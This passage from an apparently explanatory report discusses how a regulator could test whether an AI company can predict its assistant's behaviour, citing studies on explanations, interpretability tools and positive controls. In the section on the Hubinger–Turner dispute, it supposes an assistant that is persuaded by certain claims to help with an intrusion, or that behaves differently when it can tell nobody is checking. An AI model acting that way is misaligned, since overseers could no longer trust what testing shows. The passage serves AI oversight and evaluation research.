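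Hong and Roth also tested 28 people, whose accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some changed a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's answer. A regulator's staff could react the same way to a well-written account from the company, so the regulator should measure whether the account improves predictions and disregard how convincing it seems.

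The form of the explanation matters too, but a regulator can't assume that one form will always be the most useful. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave GPT-5-mini 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single short passage. For three small target models, the reasoning written before the answer increased the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while justifications written afterwards added only 3 to 4. Naming the sentence that had most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points, but when another language model rewrote the same kind of evidence more fluently, the gain was only about 2. In the study of yes/no questions, however, reasoning and later justifications had helped about equally, and Mayne and colleagues found that explanations addressed to the user helped more than the model's reasoning.

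Part of the benefit may have nothing to do with the target model, because an explanation can help a forecaster simply by pointing out what matters in the question. To check this, Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini the reasoning of one target model and asked it to predict another. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the forecaster was predicting Llama, and still added 18.2 on average when it was predicting the other two models. When Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models that had given the same answer, the share of errors removed fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36 percent to 28–33 percent.

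Most of the gain in both studies came from information about the task. Mayne and colleagues take the remainder as evidence that models know something about themselves that an outside observer doesn't. *Would this change your answer?* tested for this kind of self-knowledge in a different way and found none. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on records of their own behaviour and of each other's, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The two findings may be compatible, because one concerns what explanations contain and the other concerns what a model can learn from the same records.

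As a control, the regulator can swap in an account written about a different company's assistant and measure how much it improves the language model's predictions. The regulator should credit the company it is assessing only with improvement beyond that amount.

### Whether knowledge of the internals helps

A company might base its account on research into how its assistant works internally. The evidence on whether such knowledge improves predictions is mixed.

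Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether a language model would answer correctly after a change in conditions. They used five tasks:

- completing a sentence with the right one of two names
- judging whether a price lies within a given range
- recalling facts
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
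- following an instruction

In the price task, for example, replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign doesn't change the arithmetic. A model that solves the task systematically should still get it right, but changes like this made the models less accurate.

Their best method starts from a mechanism that earlier research had identified. To judge a price, the model has to work out whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one, and the researchers located the activations that represent this. They took those activations from a new question and inserted them into the model while it processed familiar questions. If the model then gave the new question's answer, it was probably still using the same mechanism, so they predicted that the answer was correct.

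They compared this with two kinds of baseline: the probabilities the model gave to its own output, and predictors trained on activations chosen without regard to their role in the task. Under familiar conditions, the methods based on mechanisms were about as good as the model's own probabilities or slightly better. Under changed conditions they were clearly better, and the best one improved the average score by 13.84 percent over earlier baselines, on the same ranking measure as in the study of programming tasks.

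This supports the idea that forecasts should stay accurate further from the data when they rest on knowing how a model works. But a company couldn't use the method in the regulator's test, because it involves running the target model on the test input and reading the model's answer. Huang and colleagues were predicting whether an answer would be right, not what it would be. Under the regulator's rules, the company would have to find the mechanism before the reveal and then work out what the assistant would do with each test input without running it.

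*Would this change your answer?* sets a task closer to the company's, and general-purpose tools for examining a model's internals did not help with it. A forecaster, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and estimated how likely a proposed edit was to change the model's behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the frequency moved by at most 15. In one example, Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code and misstated the range of numbers the code produced in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

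In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools that translate the target model's activations into words or lists of concepts. None of them improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools usually identified both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's output included the connection in only 0.6 percent of cases.

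Huang and colleagues began with mechanisms that others had already worked out for narrow tasks, while Opus had to use general tools to find the cause of an unfamiliar behaviour. A company that claims to understand its assistant's internals is probably in a position closer to Opus's, so the regulator should ask it to show that this knowledge improves its predictions.

The researchers gave Opus read-only access to the target model, because a forecaster that could edit the prompt or the activations could have run the experiment instead of predicting its result. They note that this leaves the highest achievable score unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without a run. The regulator has the same problem if the company shows no skill on cases far from its queries, because the company may not understand its assistant, or the rules may have made the test impossible.

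### A positive control

The regulator can tell these apart by running a positive control, a trial with a forecaster known to have the relevant understanding. If that forecaster also fails, the test is too hard.

In ALMANACS, Mills and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could use a good explanation by having it predict the answers of an artificial model whose workings they knew. GPT-4's error was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a qualitative description of how the model worked, and 0.16 with the model's weights. Relative to the forecasts made without an explanation, the last two errors correspond to skill scores of 0.44 and 0.70. GPT-4 could therefore use good explanations, so when explanations of the real models barely improved its forecasts, the likely reason was that they contained little useful information.

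The regulator can do the same with the practice model from its trial of query budgets. In that trial, teams had to discover the model's hidden rule, but here the regulator tells it to some of them:

1. It applies the same exclusion rule, query budget and method of choosing test inputs as in the real evaluation.
2. It gives one group of forecasters the query log and the rule, and another group the log alone.
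3. It calculates each group's skill by distance from the nearest query.

If the group given the rule does well on inputs far from the log and the other group doesn't, the test can detect understanding of at least this kind. If both do badly, the test inputs may be too unpredictable, and the regulator should not hold a similar result against the company. If both do well, the exclusion rule is too loose or the given rule is too easy to guess. The regulator should also try a rule that goes against common sense, such as helping students but refusing hired security testers, so that forecasters can't succeed by solving the task themselves.

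The control gives the regulator a rough standard for the company's score, though the standard is probably too high. A real assistant has no single rule that would fit on a page, so even a company that understood it well would make more errors than a forecaster who had been told the practice model's rule.

### The dispute between Hubinger and Turner

Even a company that clearly predicts well in cases far from its queries may not understand what matters most for safety. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a developer may be able to predict a model's behaviour in testable cases without having the relevant kind of understanding, and that this success need not carry over to the cases that matter. For example, the company in the running case might know exactly which claims persuade its assistant to help with an intrusion, yet not know whether the assistant would behave differently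 if it could tell that nobody was checking.

Turner answers that a developer can't predict a model in fine detail without modelling some of what happens inside it. This claim is more plausible for his test than for Chan's. A rule of thumb can produce a good set of yes/no predictions, but it gives little information about the exact probability of each next token. A developer might instead train a similar model and read the probabilities from that, so Turner's case depends heavily on his restriction on using other AI systems. He concedes that passing the test would not be enough for safety.

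Access limits partly answer Hubinger's first point. They stop the company from copying answers and make interpolation less effective, and the baselines show how much of the score those methods could still explain. The rest of the score could come from a shallow rule that happens to hold for the test inputs. The regulator can make this less likely by asking for probabilities instead of yes/no answers, in line with Turner's argument, and by checking whether the company's written account helps another forecaster.

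Access limits can't address his second point. The regulator can score a prediction only by running the test input, so every scored case is one that somebody can test. More distant test inputs show whether the company's skill carries over to new topics and wordings, but not whether it would carry over to a situation the regulator can't create.

*Would this change your answer?* acknowledges a similar limit to its own evaluation, which it calls a proxy for cases in which nobody can check the answer. It argues that a tool's failure on the proxy is a bad sign for those harder cases. For the same reason, a poor score in a prediction evaluation is more informative than a good one. If a company fails a test that informed forecasters pass in the positive control, the regulator has good reason to doubt its assurances about situations that nobody can test. The regulator still needs other evidence about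 those situations if the company passes.
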